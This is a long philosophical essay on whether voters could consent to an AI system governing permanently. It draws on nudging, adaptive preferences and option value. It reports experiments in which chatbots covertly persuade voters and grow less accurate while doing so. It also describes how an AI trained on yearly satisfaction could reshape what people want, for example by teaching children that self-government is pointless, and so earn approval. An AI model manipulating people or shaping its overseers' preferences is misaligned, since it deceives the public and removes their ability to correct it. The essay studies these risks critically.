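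Sunstein answers that the standard still rules out nudges people would resent afterwards. To choose among the rest, planners can investigate welfare directly or look at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. This is a fair answer for operations, because a hospital can follow up thousands of patients like Thomas. Nobody has followed up the citizens of countries that handed their budgets to an AI system. Most of the ten million have never had a reason to form a view, so a campaign could well create the preference its organisers then claim to respect. Preferences that change over years of living under the system raise a further problem.

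The two men also disagree about how many people want help. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a self-control issue. Sugden pointed out that the question began with "Many people believe", which is a classic nudge.

### What planners would have to know

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) that officials rarely know enough to improve on people's choices. To set a better pension default, officials would need to know how much people really value the future, how far bias distorts their choices, and what they already do to correct for it. Errors can also cancel out. A smoker may care too little about her future health but exaggerate her risk of lung cancer. If officials correct only her estimate of the risk, she may smoke more.

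Defenders can answer that somebody has to set the default, and that officials need only do better than whoever would set it otherwise. For people with unusual needs, they rely on the option to opt out. Sunstein and Thaler say that confused or ill-motivated plans are less risky when people can reject them. A worker with expensive debts to pay off can leave the pension plan, so an official who set the default without knowing about her debts has done her little harm.

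Critics doubt that opting out will stay easy. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the introduction to a debate on the subject, the academic proposals begin with automatic enrolment and move on to "downright intrusive" policies. This progression isn't inevitable, since many employers have enrolled staff automatically for years without forbidding anyone to leave. But the possibility gives voters a reason to check how easy it would be to opt out later, as well as on the first day.

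### Steering that adjusts to each person

Karen Yeung extends these worries to software in *'Hypernudge'* (2017). When a cafeteria puts the salad in front of the lasagne, everyone in the queue sees the same counter. A system that collects data can rearrange the counter for each customer, record what she takes and rearrange it again, using what it has learned from other customers. Yeung thinks this makes the steering much more powerful and harder to notice. She also doubts that clicking to agree to a privacy notice makes it acceptable.

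Calboli and Engelen argue that personalisation could also make nudges more respectful of people's own ends, because AI could help to identify what each person wants, though they warn that governments can't simply copy what has worked for businesses. An AI system that knew about the worker's debts, for example, wouldn't enrol her in the pension plan. But people can only opt out of steering they have noticed. If the government sent every voter a different leaflet, written to suit her fears, talking to her neighbours wouldn't help her find out what it was doing.

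### How much do nudges change?

How much this matters depends on how well nudges work, which researchers disagree about. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled hundreds of experiments. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), the dataset contains 447 effects from 212 publications, with an average of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move an average person past about two thirds of the people who weren't nudged.

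Mertens and colleagues found a moderate publication bias: studies with positive results were more likely to be published. In reply, Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) corrected for this bias and found that the average effect fell to about 0.04. They concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work. The blog Data Colada considers the average meaningless whatever its size, because the studies are so different. An average of text-message reminders and automatic enrolment, for example, may not describe the effect of either.

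Defaults look stronger than most other nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues, in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations across 58 studies, though it varied widely. But people can undo much of what a default does. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi and colleagues estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, partly because employees change jobs and withdraw the money.

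A strong default also makes agreement hard to interpret. By Madrian and Shea's figures, about 37 of every 86 enrolled employees wouldn't have joined under the old arrangement, and nobody can tell which ones from the list of members. Similarly, if a country adopted the AI system unless citizens objected within 90 days, nobody could tell how many of those who stayed silent had agreed.

### Choice engines

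In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) thinks AI could meet several of the objections to nudging. He begins with evidence that nudges often miss the people who need them. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it. Home energy reports save households money on average, yet some households would pay not to receive them. A nudge can therefore improve average behaviour while making people worse off overall.

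Sunstein's remedy is a "choice engine", a tool that uses some facts about a person to recommend a choice. Many shoppers overlook a fridge that costs more today but saves ten times as much over the next ten years. An AI-powered engine could tell these shoppers about the savings and leave everyone else alone. The mildest version would only list suitable options. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt and require extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one might forbid every option except the one it recommends. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) again insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, and warns that self-interested people could use such engines to manipulate others.

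Brendan McCord replies in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that people will keep the right to opt out but lose the ability to use it. As an engine performs better, following it makes more sense, and people get less practice judging for themselves. He cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams taken without it. He also argues that a manipulative engine would exploit the same habit of deference that people develop with a good one.

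A study of schoolwork can't show what decades of recommendations would do to adults, and someone who follows a satnav still chooses the destination. But McCord has identified a gap in the defence, because a right to refuse protects people only if they can sometimes tell when to use it.

### Chatbots that argue for one side

Campaigners for the AI system could also have a chatbot make their case. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by about 9 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that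 the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 16 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.

The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as they could. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When given that instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

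The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it more convincing. They look more like a by-product, so a developer that trained a campaign chatbot purely to win votes could end up with a less truthful one without intending it to lie. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. That is some reassurance about Yeung's fears, but these experiments lasted minutes and she is worried about systems that keep learning.

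Newer models persuade people better than expert humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can write, because it only tied with specially coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up had almost no connection with how much of what they were told was false.

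Persuading people to act is different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 people in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In their second experiment, talking with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore use AI to get lukewarm supporters to vote without convincing anyone new.

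In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a persuasive chatbot, something few people would otherwise do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. For eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a hypothetical ballot. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The hidden arguments had little effect partly because 40% of the people meant to receive them never did.

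A referendum would remove part of that obstacle, because voters would raise the subject themselves. In a smaller test that comes closer to this, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the effect remained three weeks later.

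If a quarter of voters had an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot, and each conversation had the full 21-point effect, the national result would move by about 5 points, enough to turn a 47% defeat into a 52% victory. Chatbots on the other side might cancel out this effect, but the debate wouldn't improve much if both sides trained their chatbots only to win. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) fears that referendums will become more frequent and their campaigns more personalised while voters deliberate less.

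### Opting out of a government

Under AI-administered policy, some decisions could still be easy to opt out of. The system might assign each patient a hospital and let her switch with one click, or draft each taxpayer's return and let her write her own instead. Libertarian paternalism is a good defense of these arrangements, because a person can leave if the system chooses badly for her, and if many people leave, officials learn that the default was bad.

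An employee who dislikes her pension plan can leave it by filling in a form, whatever her colleagues do, but a voter who dislikes the AI system can't move her share of the national health budget back to a ministry unless millions of others agree with her. The defenders answered Rizzo and Whitman by pointing to the option to leave, which limited the harm to people whose needs the planners had misjudged. Under the AI system those people can't leave, so they have to live with the planners' mistake, and officials don't learn about it from their departure.

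Voters can still collectively reverse a decision if it is temporary. If officials nudged them into a one-year trial of AI scheduling in hospitals, voters could end it at the next vote, although somebody would have to decide what happens if no vote takes place. If AI replaced the ministries and they closed, voters would have to rebuild them to leave the arrangement. It would have gone from mildly to highly paternalistic, in Sunstein's terms, without any change in the rules. Sunstein and Thaler mention an older test for justified paternalism, from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, which requires an intervention to be temporary and reversible. They thought the test pointed in sensible directions but criticised it for neglecting the inevitable effects of defaults and framing.

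The persuasion experiments give another reason to care about permanence. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. If chatbots raised support for the offer from 45% to 56% by polling day and that gain faded to the same extent, support would be back to about 47% by the following year. (This is only an illustration, because points on an agreement scale aren't votes.) The country could then end a trial, but a permanent handover would bind it to an opinion most of its citizens had held for only a few months.

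A push towards accepting may lead to a mistake that is harder to reverse than the one it is meant to prevent, even if it counters a real bias towards whatever people already have, as officials might argue. Voters who keep the ministries out of inertia can reconsider at the next referendum, but voters nudged into closing them may be unable to bring them back.

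## Does coming to like the result count as having consented?

Most of a chatbot's effect on opinion fades within months, but living under a government for decades can change people more deeply. Suppose that thirty years after the handover, pollsters in the invented country interview adults under 30, who have lived only under the AI system. They find that 93% are satisfied with it and only 4% want people to govern again. A defender could argue that these answers make up for any flaw in the original vote, because the people who live with the result approve of it.

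Research on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to the options they have, gives a reason to distrust such answers. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster uses the fable against utilitarians, who hold that policy should satisfy people's wants. On their view, the fox loses nothing if the grapes are kept from him, because he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him. If the young stopped wanting to govern because they couldn't, the 4% figure is an equally poor reason for keeping the ministries closed.

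In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes the economist Amartya Sen as saying that someone hungry, ill and homeless can still score high on happiness if he has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Sen therefore judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this idea into a list of capabilities that every government should secure. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) recounts her conversations with women in Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses, and saw nothing wrong with this because they had never known anything else. Unlike the fox, they hadn't given up something they once wanted. The young people in the poll are like them in that way, though they are healthier and richer than their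 grandparents and lack only a say in government.

In Olsaretti's example, Wendy is content in her fenced city, so she counts as staying there voluntarily. But Olsaretti's definition doesn't specify how she must have come to be content.

### One answer, four histories

Four people in the poll say that they are satisfied and have no wish to govern:

- A nurse wanted to be a politician when she was sixteen. She found out that politicians no longer decided anything, and now says that politics was always petty.
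- A teacher had the same ambition. He saw that it was hopeless and deliberately took up acting, which he has come to love.
- An engineer compared the old ministries' records with the system's and concluded that the system governs better.
- A farmer has never thought about it.

Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which someone knows her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explains the difference. Colburn's answer is that adaptive preferences result from covert influence, meaning that the true explanation of the preference would no longer hold if the person knew it. The fox can't think "I find these grapes sour only because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour for that reason. The same is true of a cinema audience that wants ice cream because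 of single frames hidden in the film. Colburn doesn't think the difference can be that one process is unconscious, because people also get hungry and sleepy without deciding to.

The nurse fails this test, because her contempt for politics depends on her not seeing where it came from. The teacher passes, because he would explain his change of mind just as an observer would. So does the engineer. The farmer probably passes too. Colburn doesn't require people to have reflected on their values, and the farmer could cheerfully agree that he is content because he is used to the system.

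Nussbaum judges an adapted preference by what it is for. She thinks some adaptation is harmless, as when a child gives up wanting to fly like a bird. To separate such cases from the troubling ones, she relies on a list of what people are entitled to, which includes political liberties. She writes that a habituated preference to go without an item on the list "will not count" in social choices. All four people's preferences fail this test, including the engineer's.

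Nussbaum's list, however, consists of opportunities, which people may decline to use. Someone who fasts for religious reasons still has the opportunity to eat. If voters could still replace the AI system and chose not to, Nussbaum would have much less to object to. After a full handover, voters no longer have that opportunity.

Serene Khader's test is less strict. In the definition Robeyns quotes, an adaptive preference is one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions that did not favour her flourishing, and that we don't think she would have formed in conditions that did. The four are safe, healthy and educated, so whether their preferences are adaptive depends on whether having a say in government is part of *basic* flourishing, a notion Khader deliberately keeps vague.

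In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it. The nurse might learn where her contempt for politics came from and still endorse it, because she decides that politics really is petty.

This test depends heavily on the quality of the reflection. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wants not to have that disobedient desire. If she reflects, she may side with obedience, but her upbringing produced that verdict too. The engineer's reflection would be worth less if the system had written all the history books he consulted. Yet the test can't require full information about every alternative, because nobody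 has full information about anything.

| | How they formed it (Colburn) | What it is for (Nussbaum) | Whether they endorse it (Bruckner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Fails | Fails | Passes if she still agrees after learning its origin |
| Teacher | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Engineer | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Farmer | Probably passes | Fails | Unknown until he reflects |

A pollster who records only that all four are satisfied can't tell them apart. Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that the category is a distraction, because when such preferences are bad, something other than their being adaptive makes them bad. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers him by identifying an error in some adaptive preferences, which is that people change the meaning of the reasons they give. The nurse, for example, may once have called politicians petty for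 quarrelling over trifles, but now use the word for any argument about public money.

### Who may call a preference adapted?

The engineer could reasonably feel insulted to hear that his opinion doesn't count because of when he was born. Terlazzo explains the insult by distinguishing two kinds of respect. The first is letting people live by their own convictions, which Nussbaum does, since she wouldn't force anyone to use the opportunities on her list. The second is accepting that people's considered convictions might be right for them. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum withholds this second kind from anyone who disagrees with the list.

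Suppose the engineer's grandmother, who remembers the ministries, holds the same opinion as he does. Terlazzo points out that Nussbaum never settles whether a preference against an item on the list is adaptive in someone who always had the opportunity. If it isn't, the grandmother's opinion counts but her grandson's doesn't, because he lost political power before he was born. He can make his opinion count only by changing it, so he has no standing to say that he doesn't miss that power.

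Terlazzo suggests instead that a preference is adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to want the same thing after careful reflection in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's would then only help people notice what might be preventing such reflection. By this standard, the engineer's view would be his own if he still held it after, say, a few years on a council with real power. If no such council exists, neither he nor his critics can find out whether he would.

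According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Khader's 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she thinks people with adaptive preferences are making reasonable choices within narrow limits, and denies that they lack autonomy. She argues that anyone who suspects adaptation should talk with them about what they would count as a good life. She also warns observers about three mistakes, all of which a reader of the poll could make.

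An observer may think that people prefer a situation when they are only making the best of it. A young woman who says she doesn't want people to govern might mean that they would do it badly now that no trained officials are left. Observers can also overlook a trade-off. In Khader's example, a woman risks catching HIV from her husband because she could lose her income and safety if she refused him sex. A young man might mind having no say in government but care more about his father's dialysis. Observers may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Someone who runs a choir and a football league may get from them what her grandparents got from politics.

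The reviewer accepts these warnings but doubts Khader's argument about autonomy. It may be wrong or useless to tell people to abandon their way of life, but it doesn't follow that their preferences are autonomous. A patient may be in denial even if his doctor has good reason not to tell him so.

Researchers disagree about how common adaptation is. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that has followed British people born in 1970. Burchardt found that among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. David Clark, however, found only limited support for the adaptation argument in research on poorer countries. A critic of the contented generation would therefore need evidence about these particular people beyond their contentment.

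### Approval that the policy produced

Even approval that passes every test comes too late to be permission. A surgeon who replaces a patient's hip without asking has wronged her, even if she is delighted when she wakes up. She may forgive him and ask him to replace the other hip, but he still lacked permission for the first operation.

Her delight is at least some evidence that the operation was a good one. How strong that evidence is depends on whether a bad operation would have pleased her too. Suppose a good AI system has a 95% chance of majority approval after thirty years, and a bad one that controls schools and news has a 90% chance. If an observer initially thinks the two are equally likely and then learns that most people approve, she should raise her probability that the system is good to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. If the system did not control schools and news, and a bad one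 had only a 20% chance of approval, she should raise it to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

An AI could come to shape the people who judge it without anyone planning this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can follow from the way developers train AI systems. Developers usually train a system to maximise a fixed score for how much people value what it does. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on a person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can change. They write R_θ(s, a, s′) for the value that someone in state of mind θ places on the AI taking action a in situation s and so bringing about situation s′.

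In their example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently values this at −100, but he would value it at +100 after becoming a conspiracy theorist.

The same numbers fit the invented country. Each year the system can either teach children that governing themselves is pointless or leave the subject alone, which everyone values at 0. People with the original outlook value a year of these lessons at −100. Suppose one year is enough to change everyone's outlook, after which they value each further year at +100. If people judge each year by the outlook they have when it begins, T years of lessons score

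−100 + 100 × (T − 1) = 100 × (T − 2).

The lessons break even after two years and beat leaving the subject alone from the third.

| Whose outlook judges all thirty years | Lessons | No lessons |
|---|---|---|
| People as they were at the start | −3,000 | 0 |
| People as they are each year | +2,800 | 0 |
| People as they are at the end | +3,000 | 0 |

A system trained to maximise satisfaction year by year would teach the lessons. Its developer could then truthfully report high satisfaction.

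Judging everything by the original outlook prevents this, but it can lock that outlook in. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, an AI serving his initial preferences would keep him one and win him back if he drifted away. This approach can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI serving his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him from quitting.

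Another remedy is to score the system on one year at a time. In the example, it would then have no incentive to teach the lessons, because its score would include the initial −100 but none of the later gains that make up for it. But short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait pleases a website's readers today but erodes their trust later, and a score based only on this year's satisfaction would leave out that later harm.

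Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. The most careful one allows the AI to act only if every outlook the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Scheduling more heart operations could pass this test, since people want to survive whatever they think of self-government, but the lessons fail it. The test would block the AI completely if even one possible outlook rated everything it does as worse than doing nothing. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a government that runs schools, since any curriculum shapes the children who follow it.

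Later work addresses which kinds of influence are acceptable. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences. They want developers to keep these changes grounded in evidence, free of manipulation, and such that people could endorse them on reflection. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in someone's moral preferences and may ignore other changes, so its developers have to find out why a change happened. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to whole populations, whose values also change across generations.

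Education may be different from other ways of influencing preferences. A boy who hates learning to read may value each lesson at −100 and, once he can read, at +100. Carroll and colleagues recognise that influence can look desirable when the story changes but the numbers stay the same. Kanwal and Tran note that societies deliberately shape preferences, for example by teaching tolerance and discouraging smoking. If approval never counted when a policy had produced it, nobody could defend schools by citing educated adults' gratitude.

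One difference is that learning to read helps a boy criticise his school, while lessons on the pointlessness of self-government make people less able to judge those lessons. The boy can read a book against compulsory education and be persuaded by it. Most real schools have both effects, since they also teach children to be proud of their country.

Richard Pettigrew offers a more general account in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, published on the Blog of the APA. He imagines a guest who admires an ornament in his host's home. She gives it to him because her family punished her as a child whenever she wanted something for herself. Her generosity is genuine and she endorses it, yet it seems wrong for the guest to take the ornament. In a second example, a person agrees to risky surgery because everything in her society has taught her that only productive lives are worth living. Her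 consent also seems less than fully effective.

Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from society and a partner. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees things, and games that once seemed dull become a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective, even though the new preference also began in unjust pressure. Holt acquired it by paying attention to the child, and could have reached a different conclusion. The host's family left her little room to decide what she wanted, and the patient's society gave her no other ideas to draw on.

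By this account, young people resemble Holt if they formed their opinion over years of dealing with the system, contesting its decisions and seeing how it treated their parents. They resemble the surgery patient if their textbooks mentioned elections only as a cause of wars. Attention alone may not be enough, since a hostage also pays close attention to her captor.

Holt's change of mind supports consent to the second child but doesn't excuse the people who forced the first. Likewise, the young generation's approval could give the system permission to continue, provided they were able to refuse, but it can't supply the consent that was missing thirty years earlier.

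### Choices that change the chooser

Voters might still reason that they should accept the system because they will be glad they did. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) examines this kind of choice in a talk, *The Transformative Experience*. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires and tell you it is amazing, but they are judging it as vampires.

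Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without it and also changes what you care about. Her main real-life example is having a child. She argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that it isn't rational to choose either to have a child or to stay childless based on what you think having one would be like for you.

Suppose twenty other countries have adopted the AI system, and 93% of their citizens like it. This is useful evidence for a voter who cares about hospital queues, because she knows quite well what a shorter wait would be like. It is much less useful if she is wondering whether to become someone who doesn't mind having no say, because the citizens' approval mainly shows that people do stop minding. She may expect to be happy afterwards and still object now, just as she might refuse a pill that would make her love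 a job she despises.

Her opponents can use Paul's argument too. A voter who has lived only under elected politicians can't know what it would be like to live without them, so she shouldn't refuse based on how she imagines it. But Paul's argument only concerns choices based on what an experience would be like, and voters on either side can also consider how many deaths the system would prevent and whether anyone could overrule it.

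Sometimes there is no single choice to examine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows is transformative, but decades later the couple may have become people they couldn't have imagined. A country could change in the same way if the system scheduled surgeries in its first year, drafted the hospital budget in its third and set taxes in its tenth. Each step might win an honest majority without voters ever being asked whether they wanted to lose all interest in governing themselves.

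### Attachment to the only government people have known

Opponents of the system may have adaptive preferences too. Today's voters have lived only under human government. A man who defends delays and muddle as part of democracy may have come to value them because he saw no prospect of anything better.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to detect such attachment to the status quo. Their main case is a safe and affordable way of making people more intelligent. They ask anyone who thinks this would be bad whether making people less intelligent would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present level is the best one. Bostrom and Ord reason that when a quantity could take many values and very few of them are best, the actual value is unlikely to be one of those few, in a passage quoted by LessWrong's *Reversal test*. They add that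 people can often meet this challenge.

Suppose AI makes 5% of a country's spending decisions, and a voter opposes both raising this to 20% and reducing it to 1%. She needs a reason for staying at 5%. She might say that officials have time to check 5% of decisions but not 20%, or that each change disrupts hospitals for a year. Other people can investigate both claims. If she can't offer a reason like these, habit is a likely explanation for her preference.

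Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs modifying and is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. The invented offer shows one limit. AI's share of decisions can go up or down by a point, but final authority can't, because either somebody can reverse the system's decisions or nobody can. A voter can therefore admit that 5% is arbitrary and still oppose handing over final authority without contradiction.

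For the handover itself, she could imagine the opposite history. Suppose AI had governed the country for two centuries, and a movement proposed replacing it with elected ministers, which would mean 4,000 more hospital deaths a year. If she would reject the ministers in that world and reject the AI in this one, familiarity probably explains part of her resistance. If she would accept the ministers despite the extra deaths, her attachment to self-government doesn't depend on having grown up with it. Few people can be sure how they would answer, because they would have been brought up differently in that world.

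Under Terlazzo's standard, each generation should find out whether its preference survives a real chance to live the other way. Voters who still have their ministries can try the AI system for a few years and compare. Their grandchildren could make that comparison only if someone had kept a human government for them to try.

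## Can consent permit something that cannot be undone?

A kidney donor can't have her kidney back, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes her consent invalid. Surgeons also amputate legs and remove wombs with their patients' permission. If people can agree to permanent losses, it isn't obvious why ten million voters couldn't agree to close their ministries for good. But most legal systems won't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, even if he signed it willingly. Philosophers disagree about whether the problem is that the sale is permanent.

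### Selling yourself

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known explanation of why slavery contracts should not be enforced in *On Liberty* (1859), even though he thought society should not stop adults from harming only themselves. Mill would normally leave people alone out of respect for their liberty. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, so respect for it can't be a reason to enforce the sale. As Mill writes, "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." He also treats a voluntary choice as evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. A worker who stays when he could resign keeps providing this evidence, but a slave doesn't, because he can't leave.

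His point about evidence applies to governments too. If voters can dismiss the AI system every four years and choose to keep it, their choice is some evidence that it serves them. Once they can't dismiss it, the main evidence of their approval is what they tell pollsters, and the system may have shaped their answers.

Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery. He reports Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time, and he suggests that people should have some way to withdraw from any contract that isn't about money. But he adds that someone who withdraws owes something to those he encouraged to rely on him. On this view, a developer that had spent billions on the system could ask for compensation if the country ended the contract, but it couldn't insist on continuing to govern.

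Feinberg noticed in *Legal Paternalism* (1971) that Mill favours political metaphors, comparing a person's authority over himself to a state's sovereignty over its territory. Feinberg took the comparison more seriously than Mill did, and in *Harm to Self* (1986) he used it against Mill's argument against voluntary slavery. He distinguishes the number of options a person has from her right to decide what happens in her own life. A state that aimed to preserve options could ban cigarettes and fried food, because they shorten people's lives and so reduce the number of choices they make. Respecting the right to decide means letting people trade their future options for something they value more. Feinberg imagines a benevolent man who becomes a slave in return for ten million dollars, paid in advance to medical research, and asks whether this is any stranger than risking one's life to climb mountains.

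Feinberg also imagines the Canadian Parliament voting unanimously to join the United States, but being prevented by Soviet threats and a British Commonwealth boycott. Canada could fairly complain that other countries had violated its autonomy. So Feinberg finds nothing incoherent in a sovereign people giving up its sovereignty.

This example gives only limited support to a handover. It shows that outsiders shouldn't stop Canada from joining the United States, but not that Canadians could never change their minds afterwards. Canadians would also become American voters, whereas the ten million would lose their say. Arneson points out in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a country is entitled to base its policies on "dreams and delusions" without foreign troops arriving to correct them. A country's right to be left alone therefore doesn't depend on how well it decides,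 so that right can't show that its people have validly consented to a handover.

Feinberg doesn't want courts to enforce slavery contracts either, but his reasons differ from Mill's. Because the surrender is total and irrevocable, he thinks that the standard of voluntariness must be higher than for almost any other agreement, and that no test may be reliable enough to meet it. He suggests that it is better to wrongly turn away a hundred willing slaves than to wrongly accept one unwilling one. Taken literally, this means that a court that puts the probability of genuine consent at p should enforce the contract only if

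p > 100 × (1 − p),

which requires p to be above 99%. If a similar standard applied to a permanent handover, a referendum would have trouble meeting it. Some yes voters would not have read the proposal, and others would have changed their minds for a few months after talking to a chatbot.

### Losing an option or losing the power to choose

A kidney donor loses an organ but still decides what happens to the rest of her body. Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about hypothetical contracts), quoted by Sneddon, argues that the main reason to refuse a slavery contract is to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. This explains why courts can accept the donor's consent and reject the slave's, although neither person can undo what they agreed to.

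On this account, tearing up a railway line is like donating a kidney. The track may never be rebuilt, but the country can still run buses along the route and vote out the minister who closed the line. Handing over final authority, by contrast, removes the country's means of responding to mistakes, including ones nobody has foreseen.

Mill worried about more than permanence. In his letters he also objected to the contracts of coolie labourers, which he regarded as a form of slavery even though they usually ran for a fixed number of years. Like a slavery contract, they gave someone else wide power over the worker's life.

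That shared feature also helps with an awkward case for Dworkin's principle. A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion, knowing she will die without it. Her refusal ends all her future choices, yet most doctors would respect it. If consent could never permit the loss of the power to choose, they would have to treat her by force. But when she dies, nobody gains power over her, whereas a slave's owner can use his power against the slave every day. A handover is more like the slave's case, because the voters' power passes to the system. A well-designed system might never misuse that power, but the voters would have to be right about that for as long as the system lasted.

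Doctors usually respond to irreversible operations by asking for better consent, not by refusing to operate. Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, will normally pay for a sterilisation only if the patient signed a consent form at least 30 days earlier. The wait gives patients time to reconsider, but it also prevents some women who want the operation from having it when they need it. A similar wait before a country hands policy over to an AI would also have drawbacks, so it matters how valuable the chance to reconsider is.

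### What a way out is worth

Economists worked out how to value that chance while studying forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article the same year, considered irreversible investments. A country that preserves an ancient forest this year can still turn it into farmland next year, but it can't get the forest back after felling it. If people are likely to learn more about the forest's value, keeping it has an advantage that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls this advantage quasi-option value, though many economists just call it option value, and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

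Suppose the invented country is planning for two periods and measures benefits and losses relative to keeping its present government. The AI system would bring a benefit of 10 in the first period. There is a 0.8 probability that it has no hidden fault, in which case it would bring another 10 in the second period. If it has a fault, it would bring a loss of 30 in that period instead. The country could adopt the system permanently, refuse it, or wait one period, learn whether it has a fault, and then decide. It could also adopt the system now and keep enough trained officials to take over again, which would reduce the total benefit by 2.

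| | No fault (0.8) | Fault (0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt permanently | 20 | −20 | 12 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then choose | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Adopt with a working exit | 18 | 8 | 16 |
| Adopt with an exit that fails | 18 | −22 | 10 |

Having a working exit reduces what the country receives in the first period to 8. In the second period, the country receives 10 if the system is sound and it stays, or nothing if the system is faulty and it leaves, for an average of 8.

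To see where the improvement comes from, let X be the system's benefit in the second period. A country that has to commit in advance receives the average of X, which is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A country that can look first keeps the system only if X is positive, and receives 8 on average. The difference is the option value, in essentially the form that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives for the forest:

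E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0) = 8 − 2 = 6.

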